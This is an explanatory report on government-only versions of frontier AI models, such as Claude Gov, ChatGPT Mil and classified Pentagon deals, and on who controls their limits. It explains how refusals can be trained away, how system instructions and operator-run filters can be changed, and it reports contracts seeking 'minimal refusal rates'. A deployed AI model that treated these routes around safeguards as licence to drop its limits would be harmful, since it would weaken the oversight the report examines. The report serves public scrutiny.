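# Government-only versions of frontier AI models for national security agencies, and who controls them

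## What is a government version of a frontier AI model, and what does control over it mean?

A government version of a frontier AI model is an edition of one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems that its maker has trained, configured or licensed for public agencies on terms the public does not get. In June 2025 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that only agencies working in classified settings may use. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the company wrote that agencies at the top of US national security were already using the models. It listed strategic planning, intelligence analysis and threat assessment among the possible uses, and said the models "refuse less" when they handle classified material.

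That announcement is typical of the evidence on this subject. Nobody disputes that Claude Gov exists. Anthropic says it went through the same safety testing as the company's other models, but outsiders don't have the access they would need to repeat the tests. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reports that the models can run in top secret environments, but the only source for this is one unnamed person. Anthropic did not disclose which agencies use the models or what those agencies ask for.

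The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that a company trains on large datasets and can then put to many uses. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. In this report, "developer" means the company that trains the model.

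### How a model comes to accept or refuse a request

Suppose an intelligence analyst pastes a foreign government's cable, marked secret, into a chat window and asks for a summary. Whether she gets one depends on several things, and different people control each one.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to produce text. The developer first adjusts the weights until the model predicts an enormous body of text well, which gives it knowledge and fluency. More training then shapes its conduct. The developer supplies examples of good answers, ranks alternative answers and shifts the weights towards the preferred ones. Anthropic trains its public models using a long document of values. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses this text directly, both to produce synthetic training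 data and to rank responses. When a model refuses a user's request, the refusal often originates in this later training. A model trained for the general public may well refuse to help an analyst with a document marked secret, since such a document in a public chat window usually points to a leak. Whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to accept these requests.

The system instructions come next. These are text that the developer or the customer places before the conversation, and the user often never sees them. An agency could use them to tell the model that all its users hold clearances and that secret documents are normal. Whether the model then agrees to read such documents depends on how firmly the developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a "chain of command" for conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from the businesses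 that build on its models, and from users. Some rules are hard, and the model should follow them whatever a customer or user writes, for example by refusing to help with a bomb. Others are defaults that customers and users can change, so the model should generally insult a user who asks it to for fun. If the refusal to read secret documents is only a default, the agency can remove it with one line in the system instructions.

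None of these controls is fully reliable. OpenAI concedes in the same text that its models do not yet fully behave as intended, partly because training cannot cover every situation and models sometimes learn the wrong thing from it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

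Developers therefore surround the model with a safety stack of filters, monitors and rules that are separate from its training. A classifier, for example, is a program that scores a request or an answer and can block it. The analyst's model might summarise the cable, but a filter could still block the summary. Whoever runs the servers can usually adjust or switch off such a filter without changing the weights, so it matters a good deal who runs them.

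The remaining layers are rules for people. A usage policy is the developer's written list of what customers may do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud. A contract can loosen that policy for one customer. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows contracts that fit the limits to an agency's mission and legal powers, and gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected government bodies. In that example, the bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stay in place. The page covers only models at the second level of Anthropic's own risk scale, so it is a poor guide to any contracts for stronger ones. Such a contract would permit our analyst's request but would not make the model comply.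 More importantly, a contractual ban does not itself prevent a forbidden use. It gives the developer grounds to object or end the service if it finds out.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon for classified work contains every layer. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes its terms (the Defense Department now uses "Department of War" as a secondary name). By OpenAI's account, the department gets safety-trained models through the cloud only, OpenAI runs and updates the safety stack, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", meaning any use the law permits, in place of the developer's own list of banned uses. It also contains limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which refer largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI published excerpts and its own reading of them, so only the two parties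 know how the layers work in practice.

### What a classified network is, and why scrutiny stops there

The US military runs separate computer networks for different levels of secrecy. The Department of Defense's *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified data, SIPRNet for secret data, and another service for top secret data. NIPRNet connects to the internet, while SIPRNet and the top secret network JWICS are isolated from outside networks, according to International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026).

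Cloud companies that want this business must meet the rules of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's network operator. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they hold. At Impact Level 2, the lowest, government offices may share a cloud with businesses and the public and reach it over the internet. Levels 4 and 5 hold unclassified information that still needs protection because of the law or the mission. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret. Users reach it over private SIPRNet connections or specially approved circuits, and the company must run it entirely on dedicated infrastructure, separate from the rest of its business. For information above secret, the intelligence agencies offer their own approved cloud services. A classified deployment is a model running on a network approved for secret or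 top secret information.

Ordinary scrutiny of an AI model comes mostly from outsiders who use it. A security researcher or a journalist opens an account, tries a few hundred requests, and publishes which ones the model fulfilled. They cannot do this with a model on a classified network because they cannot log in. Even a security clearance would not be enough. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know*, a notice for staff, explains that people with a clearance may see only the information they also need for their job. An insider who does see something troubling is not free to publish it.

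American law treats government secrecy as a trade-off with public knowledge. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classified information, starts from the principle that Americans should "be informed of the activities of their Government" and then adds that national defence has always required keeping some information secret. The public cannot test claims about a classified model as it can with a publicly available one, so it mostly has to decide whom to believe. Congressional committees, inspectors general and courts are supposed to do the checking that the public cannot, but how far their oversight extends to these models is a separate and difficult question.

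### Three kinds of government access

News reports tend to run together three arrangements that raise quite different worries.

The simplest government version is a commercial model running in a secure cloud. Nextgov/FCW noted that before Claude Gov, government customers could already use two ordinary Anthropic models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud service. The security comes from the facilities and network, so the customer gains privacy and the model's behavior need not change. DISA expects a secret-level cloud to be an exact or close copy of what the provider sells commercially.

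Claude Gov is the clear case of an altered model, since Anthropic itself advertises different behaviour. Anthropic's published values may not apply in full to such models. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, the company writes that the text covers its mainline, general-access models and that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. Anthropic does not name those models there, so counting Claude Gov among them would be a guess.

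Product names are little help in telling these two apart. Claude for Government is a different product from Claude Gov. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reported a discount on Claude for Government for federal, state and local bodies, under an agreement that includes environments for sensitive but unclassified work. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Gov, which FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* called a specialised version of the chatbot. That description could fit a retrained model or an ordinary one in a different wrapper.

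In the third arrangement, exclusive access, a small group uses capabilities that others lack, including the people who should check that group. The model itself may be unaltered. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model named Mythos Preview to about 50 partners and withheld it from everyone else, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Congressional Research Service reports that a successor, Mythos 5, went in June to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government, while the public got a related model that Anthropic described as made safe for general use. Exclusive access depends on the gap in capability and how long it lasts, and need not involve secrecy or a government customer.

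One deployment can combine all three. For example, an agency could in principle hold an altered copy of an unreleased model on a top secret network. They are still worth distinguishing because they give officials different advantages over the public. A secure cloud alone adds only privacy, an altered model refuses fewer requests, and an unreleased model gives them more power than anyone outside can match.

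### Control is different from market share

Control here means the power to decide what a system does and to change its limits. It is separate from market share, because a company can sell more systems than anyone else and have no control over them.

The number of companies supplying a government's AI does not determine how concentrated control over it is. If a ministry bought AI from four suppliers in equal shares, a competition regulator would find no dominant firm. But one official might still control all four systems by deciding which offices may use them, for which tasks, and with which filters switched on. Conversely, if a single supplier held the whole market but three independent bodies had to agree before anyone altered the model's limits, control would be fairly well spread despite the monopoly.

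The Pentagon's recent history partly fits the first pattern. In July 2025 four American AI companies, including Anthropic, signed defence contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until early 2026 Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that bars a supplier from defence systems on security grounds.

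By September, about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, the department's technology chief. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). For unclassified work, models from xAI and OpenAI had joined Google's in a single department portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

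Michael's reason for having several suppliers is sensible, since the leading company in this industry changes every few months. But having several also gives the customer more control, because a supplier that declines some use is easier to replace when it is one of four than when it is the only one. The customer's bargaining power therefore grows as the market gets more competitive. The power to set limits on use could become concentrated in the customer even as market share spreads out among suppliers.

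Officials can also control a model without buying anything. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and its publicly available counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers until the department lifted the order 18 days later, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Control over a system means being able to direct it or to stop an order. Ordinary users, such as analysts, give the system tasks within limits that others have set. People who can direct it decide what it is for or change those limits. People can stop an order if, in practice, their refusal would prevent it from being carried out, as when an engineer will not disable a filter. A deployment might have a hundred thousand users but very few people with either kind of control.

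### The claim and its rival

The claim to be tested is that government versions put very capable AI under the control of a few people. The argument begins with the small number of companies that can build these models. A government version may drop refusals that apply to other users, and an "all lawful purposes" clause lets the government choose its uses according to its own reading of the law. Secrecy excludes most people who might object, and an executive hierarchy answers to a few people at the top. Some writers also argue that such a group could use AI to take or keep power unlawfully, but the claim about control does not depend on that.

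The rival claim is that these versions put AI under lawful public authority, where decisions about war and intelligence belong. Officials hold their posts under statute, answer to courts and legislators, and serve a government that voters can remove, while the executives who write usage policies are unelected. The Pentagon made roughly this argument against Anthropic when it insisted, as Vincent reported, that defence software be available for all lawful purposes. OpenAI defended its own deal by appealing to "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process". Anthropic accepts part of the argument, since one criterion on its exceptions page is how much independent and democratic oversight an agency is under.

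The rival claim has some support, because courts do review how officials treat a supplier. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down one of the Pentagon's two findings against Anthropic as unconstitutional, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. But those cases were about whom the government buys from. A dispute over an agency's secret use of a model would be much harder to bring to court, because the people affected might never learn of it.

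The two claims conflict less than they seem to, since an official can have lawful authority and still be one of only five people who have it. That concentration should also be compared with the earlier arrangement, in which a small group of company executives had control, not the public. Control may also have been divided rather than transferred. If OpenAI does run its own filters on the Pentagon's classified work, the department chooses the uses and the company keeps some control over the limits. Much depends on whether someone would notice an illegal order from a senior official and be in a position to refuse it, which is difficult to observe.

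## Which classified and government-only deployments have there been since 2024?

The US government has had a frontier model on a top secret network since May 2024. By September 2026 its defence department was also offering chatbots from three companies to a workforce of about three million. Most of what outsiders know about deployments between those dates comes from press releases, which tend to come out before the systems are in use. A company may announce a product months before security officials approve it, and an approved product may still go unused.

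### The first models on classified networks

The first of these models was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that Microsoft switched on for American intelligence agencies in early May 2024, in a cloud with no internet connection. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* the company's claim that no major language model had run fully cut off from the internet before. Microsoft had spent 18 months on the project and overhauled an AI supercomputer in Iowa for it. The model was static, so it could read the files an analyst gave it but would not learn from them. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive whose team built the system, said this was to keep the model from picking up a secret from one question and revealing it in answer to another. He estimated that about 10,000 people could in theory use it.

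The model was live, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it. More than eight months later, on 16 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models, had approval to run in its top secret cloud under the intelligence agencies' security rules. Phillips (2025) reports in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* that DISA, the Pentagon's network operator, approved the same service for secret data in early February. Phillips doesn't say whether this service is the system that Chappell described, but Microsoft is unlikely to have built a second one. Microsoft told agencies that they would get the same capabilities as its commercial customers, so this looks like an ordinary model in a secure cloud.

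In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US agencies and contractors working on defence and national security. Meta gives away Llama's weights, so customers can run and retrain their own copies. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 partner companies. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organisations, was retraining Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. IBM was bringing it to data centres that national security agencies manage themselves. Clegg gave no price, and the only agency he named as taking up the offer was the State Department, in a partnership on civilian problems. Agencies can run Llama on their own machines without involving Meta, so Meta may not know how much classified use there is.

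In the same month, Anthropic and Palantir announced that the Claude 3 and 3.5 models were available to US intelligence and defence agencies on a network approved for secret data. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence services. Anthropic had trained the models, but officials used them through Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, in an environment that Palantir had got accredited. Any account of who controlled the deployment therefore has to cover all three companies and the agencies.

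Of these deployments, Claude's also has the best-documented link to combat. Claude ran on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. This account of the Journal's report comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, and neither the contract papers nor the company announcements confirm the claim.

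DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that, among the developers first lined up for the Pentagon's AI platform, only Anthropic had its models built into classified workflows. Some accounts go further and describe Claude as the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud before 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that DISA had cleared OpenAI's models for secret defence work a year earlier, so DefenseScoop's narrower claim seems safer. It and Microsoft's statement could both be true if the Pentagon had approved OpenAI's models but had not yet connected them to the systems its staff relied on.

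### Government editions of the chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov on 28 January 2025 for federal, state and local agencies. It differed from OpenAI's commercial products mainly in its hosting. *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) describes GPT-4o, then the company's flagship model, with many of the features of ChatGPT Enterprise, its business product. An agency installs ChatGPT Gov in its own section of Microsoft's cloud, which makes it easier to meet security rules up to Impact Level 5, the level for sensitive unclassified data. OpenAI's ordinary usage policies applied, and the company was only "evaluating" a move to Microsoft's classified regions.

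Claude Gov followed in June 2025, and Anthropic advertised its changes in behaviour from the start. A month later, Anthropic said that these models ran on Amazon infrastructure and that its earliest federal deployments had begun more than a year before. Those deployments therefore predate the Palantir arrangement, although Anthropic did not name the agencies. It also said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose research includes nuclear deterrence, would make Anthropic's AI available to more than 10,000 scientists and staff. There is no public count of users for Claude Gov itself.

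### What the $200 million agreements were worth

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed contracts directly with four AI developers. OpenAI's came first, on 16 June, and on 14 July the office announced contracts with Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). All four are prototype agreements, a type of defence contract exempt by law from most ordinary procurement rules. Each has a ceiling of $200 million, which makes the combined ceiling $800 million.

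A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, while an obligation is money it has legally committed. The department obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of award, one percent of the ceiling. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* still describes the award as more solid than most, because the project was due to finish in July 2026. Many big Pentagon technology contracts spread the announced total over several years and guarantee only a small part of it.

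Later figures don't support that optimism. HigherGov's page for the agreement, *HQ08832590012*, still showed obligations of about $2.0 million when officials last modified the contract record on 31 March 2026. By then they had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar. The page covers only this agreement, so OpenAI may have earned more from the department through other contracts. For the other three developers, Anthropic's announcement and Albon's article give only maximum contract values.

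Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million equalled 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed, so losing it would have hurt the company little. If the department had leverage over these companies, it probably came from access to future work and the government's legal powers over suppliers.

The agreements were not public until The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records, and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. The four companies had promised prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Clauses common to all four contracts also commit the companies to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on what their models can do, forecast risks and take part in simulated crises. The Pentagon may in return share test data,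 briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for AI. In its own announcement, Anthropic also described prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, in this case using the department's material.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The contracts show a closer relationship than a software sale, but they don't establish that the companies shaped policy, because the pages don't show what the department did with the advice.

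OpenAI and Google had loosened their rules on military work before they won their awards. According to The Intercept, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its pledge against weapons and surveillance work in 2025. Even so, when OpenAI won its award in June 2025, a company official told Breaking Defense that every use had to comply with policies that prohibited developing or using weapons. On 27 February 2026, an amendment extended OpenAI's work to classified networks and provided for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements for classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for those documents when it published, so OpenAI's is the only classified deal whose contract text is even partly public.

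### GenAI.mil

The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon opened on 9 December 2025 where its staff can use commercial AI models on sensitive unclassified data. It launched with one product, Google's Gemini for Government, which ran on a commercial cloud approved for Impact Level 5 (Google Cloud, 2025). Unlike a model on an isolated network, Gemini can check its answers against Google Search, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025).

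At launch, staff saw a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link, and people in one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cleared up the confusion and told every member of the department to log in and use AI daily.

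The department has published a running count of people who have used the site:

- 1.1 million by February 2026, in Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026)
- 1.3 million by 1 May, in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*
- 1.6 million by late June, in a later notice from the Department of War
- 1.7 million by 31 August, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported

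These numbers include everyone who has used the site at all, so they don't show how often people use it. In May the department also reported "tens of millions" of prompts over five months. Even if that meant almost 100 million, the average user had sent fewer than 80, or about one every two days, so usage was broad but probably light for many people.

Adding more models took much longer than the announcements implied. In February 2026 the Department of War announced that it would bring ChatGPT to the platform. Breaking Defense wrote that it was joining Gemini and xAI's Grok there, but neither ChatGPT nor Grok was available yet. According to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the Pentagon had signed an agreement for Grok around the time of the December launch but had not deployed it by late August. An OpenAI official predicted in June that ChatGPT would arrive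 in early July, but both products went live on 31 August.

A former defence official who took part in this kind of testing told Nextgov/FCW that DISA has to find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. The work on ChatGPT began in February and took more than six months.

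The new products were ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. Grok's supplier signed as xAI in 2025, but it is named as SpaceXAI in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article and as Starshield AI in the Department of War's release. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official Pentagon account by Lopez, presents the three chatbots as a way to get a second and third opinion. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov/FCW that they do not want to use the models on this platform for combat, and the uses they named were mostly paperwork, planning and logistics. DefenseScoop reports that Claude was on the original list for the site but was dropped because of the dispute with Anthropic.

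### The classified agreements of May 2026

On the morning of 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced that seven companies would put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that NVIDIA backs. A few hours later the Pentagon's technology office added Oracle, and Oracle (2026) confirmed it the same day. The department's release now lists all eight companies.

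The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. They allow "lawful operational use". The Pentagon published neither the contracts nor any start dates, and Breaking Defense could not establish how much the companies would earn, "if anything". A spokesperson said that some of the eight companies already had contracts while others were still settling details. DefenseScoop asked whether all eight were authorised to operate on the networks and got no answer.

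The eight companies also offer less choice of models than their number suggests. The department called all of them "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies", but its technology chief, Emil Michael, described a mixture of proprietary model companies, open-source suppliers and infrastructure firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX develop proprietary frontier models. NVIDIA and Reflection are presumably the open-source suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are there at least partly to run other companies' models. If one developer withdrew, the department could turn to a handful of others, which is a big change from relying on Anthropic.

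By Michael's account, most classified work had moved away from Anthropic by September, so some of these models must have been handling it by then. It is unclear how that work is divided among the eight. In May, Breaking Defense mentioned reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the administration's ban, so the company's exclusion was not complete at that point. Those reports are the only evidence here for that deployment, and the NSA's terms of access are unknown.

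Civilian agencies have meanwhile gone back to buying from Anthropic on a larger scale. Business Today reports that under an agreement of 27 October 2026, federal, state, local and tribal bodies get 40 percent off usage of Claude, with no minimum spend. The agreement replaces a $1-per-user offer due to expire at the end of that month. Anthropic says that around 500 US government organisations use Claude, and that weekly users of Claude for Government have grown about eightfold since February. Nobody has verified these figures independently. The agreement does not lift the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, which Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider on 13 October.

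### The deployments side by side

The table lists a dollar ceiling only for the four prototype agreements. "Not public" means that the announcements and contract papers discussed above do not include the information.

| Supplier | Product | Customer | Level of secrecy | Ceiling value | Who hosts it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with OpenAI's models | Isolated GPT-4 (May 2024); Azure OpenAI | US intelligence agencies; later also the Pentagon | Top secret; secret from February 2025 | Not public | Microsoft | Approved at all levels since early 2025; extent of use not public |
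| Meta | Llama (November 2024) | US agencies and contractors; four allied countries | Depends on the host | None; open weights | Agencies, contractors or cloud companies | Open to use; extent of classified use not public |
| Anthropic, through Palantir | Claude 3 and 3.5 (November 2024) | US defence and intelligence agencies | Secret | Not public | Palantir, on Amazon's cloud | Pentagon replacing Claude; other agencies' use not public |
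| OpenAI | ChatGPT Gov (January 2025) | Federal, state and local agencies | Unclassified, up to Level 5 | Not public | The agency, in Microsoft's cloud | Not public; the Pentagon now has ChatGPT Mil |
| Anthropic | Claude Gov (June 2025) | National security agencies | Classified; top secret according to one unnamed source | Not public | Amazon infrastructure | Pentagon phasing out Anthropic; other agencies' use not public |
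| OpenAI | Prototype agreement (June 2025) | Pentagon | Classified networks from February 2026 | $200 million; about $2 million obligated by March 2026 | OpenAI says cloud only, with its own safety stack | Runs to June 2027 |
| Anthropic | Prototype agreement (July 2025) | Pentagon | Varies by project | $200 million | Varies by project | Two-year term; supply-chain designation in force |
| Google | Prototype agreement (July 2025) | Pentagon | Follow-up deal covers classified networks | $200 million | Not public | Follow-up contract not yet released |
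| xAI | Prototype agreement (July 2025) | Pentagon | Follow-up deal covers classified networks | $200 million | Not public | Follow-up contract not yet released |
| Google | Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | Pentagon staff | Unclassified, Level 5 | No separate figure | Google's cloud | Live since 9 December 2025 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | Pentagon staff | Unclassified, Level 5 | No separate figure | An environment separate from the public service | Live since 31 August 2026 |
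| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | Pentagon staff | Unclassified, Level 5 | No separate figure | Not public | Live since 31 August 2026 |
| Eight companies | AI for classified networks (May 2026) | Pentagon | Secret and top secret | Not public | Not public | Some in use; full list of approvals not public |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and API (October 2026) | Federal, state, local and tribal bodies | Unclassified | No minimum spend | Anthropic and major cloud companies | New terms since 27 October 2026 |

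### Outside the United States

Much less information is available about other countries. In November 2024, Meta opened Llama to American agencies and to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024). The latter four countries, which share intelligence closely with the United States, received permission to use the models, but NDTV names no ministry or agency that had done so. Palantir said in its announcement with Anthropic that it was providing AI to the US government "and its allies", but did not name the allies.

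Outsiders can learn little from American documents about what Britain or France may have bought from other suppliers or built on open models. The Pentagon advertises its AI contracts as a sign of strength, publishes award notices and can be sued for its records. Without such disclosure, a government could run a comparable system on a secret network and leave little for outsiders to find. The lack of a French or British entry in the table is therefore very weak evidence that no such systems exist.

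In July 2026 the defence news site C4ISRNET reported that Chinese military researchers had used commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help train AI systems for defence. There is no sign that they had a special contract or a government version. The available evidence does not show what Chinese developers supply to their own armed forces, which would be a closer parallel to the American deployments.

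## How do the government versions differ from the public ones?

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have much of a public record of how their models' behaviour changes for national security customers. Anthropic advertised its changes. OpenAI's record is mostly contract documents that the company says were never final. The Intercept's reporting on the Google and xAI contracts mentions no change in how their models respond, but officials redacted much of the contracts' text.

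### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

In its announcement of Claude Gov, Anthropic says the models refuse less often when working with classified material and better understand intelligence and defence documents. It says they are also more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and better at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic says it built the models using direct feedback from government customers. It named no languages, published no scores and did not explain how it made the changes.

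A government model can be more skilled than the public version and still follow the same rules. For example, a model that reads a rare dialect can give an analyst more translations without any change to its limits. Cybersecurity is a harder case, because a model that can explain how an intruder got into one network may also be better at finding a way into another.

The change in refusals affects control more directly, and Anthropic described it as narrow. A model that accepts documents marked secret could still refuse to design a weapon. But Anthropic did not publish a list of the refusals it kept, so outsiders cannot check whether the change was that narrow. The company's assurance about safety testing doesn't settle this, since two models can take the same tests and get different scores.

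Other government editions may not be retrained at all. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions only two differences in ChatGPT Gov, its hosting and a set of administrative controls, so an official using it would probably get much the same answers as an office worker with a business subscription.

### Which usage rules Anthropic waives

Government agencies may also have different rules from other customers. Anthropic's public policy bans the use of Claude to develop or operate software for weapons, including "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also bans tracking people without their consent, and gives battlefield management as an example. An army that followed these rules could use Claude for payroll and most paperwork, but not for much of its operations room work.

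Anthropic began to loosen the rules for intelligence agencies when it first offered them Claude 3. *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. The other bans stayed in place. The announcement did not list domestic surveillance among them, but by March 2026 Anthropic's page on exceptions did.

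When deciding whether to grant an exception, Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, the safeguards in place, whether the model suits the task, and how willing the agency is to keep talking with the company. An agency that wants wider terms therefore has some reason to tell Anthropic what it is doing.

Private customers can also get looser limits. Anthropic runs programmes through which users doing cybersecurity or life sciences work can apply for adjusted filters. A government exception can go further, because it changes which uses the rules forbid.

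The published exceptions don't account for the most serious use that journalists have reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude to identify bombing targets in Iran, which, if true, goes beyond foreign intelligence analysis on any ordinary reading. The military may have broken its terms, or the parties may have counted target identification as analysis, but it seems more likely that the contract waived far more restrictions than Anthropic's public page indicates.

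Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator with private as well as public sources, supports that reading in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026). He reports that the red lines in Anthropic's 2025 contract included bans on mass domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons without a human in the chain of decisions that leads to a killing. If those were the main limits, they were much narrower than the company's public policy, which bans targeting software whether or not a human is involved. But Mowshowitz had not seen the contract's wording, and he says the details matter.

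Police forces appear to have had less success getting exceptions. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's usage policy. The current policy lets them use Claude for legal research, but not to suggest whom to investigate, arrest or charge.

An agency may not need a waiver if it gets the model through a company other than the developer. Several OpenAI employees have said that the Pentagon was using the company's models in 2023, when OpenAI's rules banned military use. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* explains that the Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft, which held a licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's own classified contract of February 2026 needs few waivers because it allows "all lawful purposes", with some limits.

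### Whether the published constitution applies

Anthropic may not train its military models on its constitution, the document it uses to train Claude's values. When it published the constitution in January 2026, the company's Amanda Askell confirmed that it applied only to models offered to the general public, for example through Anthropic's website. A spokesperson said that Anthropic would not necessarily train the models it deploys to the US military on the same constitution. A military model might therefore lack the instruction against helping anyone seize or keep power unconstitutionally, as in a coup.

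"Not necessarily" could mean that Anthropic trained its military models on most of the constitution with a few passages changed, on a different text, or on none. The first Claude Gov models came out seven months before the January 2026 constitution, so Anthropic can hardly have trained them on its final version. No public account describes which values guided their training.

Breunig (2026) argues in *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* that this gap matters more than the dispute over contract terms. Breunig thinks military buyers should ask which constitution or similar document the developer has built into the model, since every lab makes such choices in training. The advice is meant for a military that fears too many limits, but it is just as useful to people who fear too few. Even if a contract explicitly forbids a use, the model may still readily help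 with it if the developer left the relevant values out of its training.

A commentary published by the University of Oxford cites the military's use of Claude for targeting in Iran in arguing for strong human rights safeguards in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Such safeguards could make a real difference for the public models but would do little for a military model that Anthropic trains on something else, so the first step would be to find out which models the constitution covers.

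### The "minimal refusal rates" papers

Anthropic advertised fewer refusals for one kind of material, but the Pentagon appears to have asked OpenAI for something much broader. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an amended version of OpenAI's prototype agreement, numbered P00003, which the government released in the outlet's lawsuit over government records. OpenAI's required deliverables include "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". Mission Models are defined as OpenAI models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The paperwork doesn't explain what the problem sets are or which requests the models should stop refusing.

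OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February 2026. It indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded version P00003.

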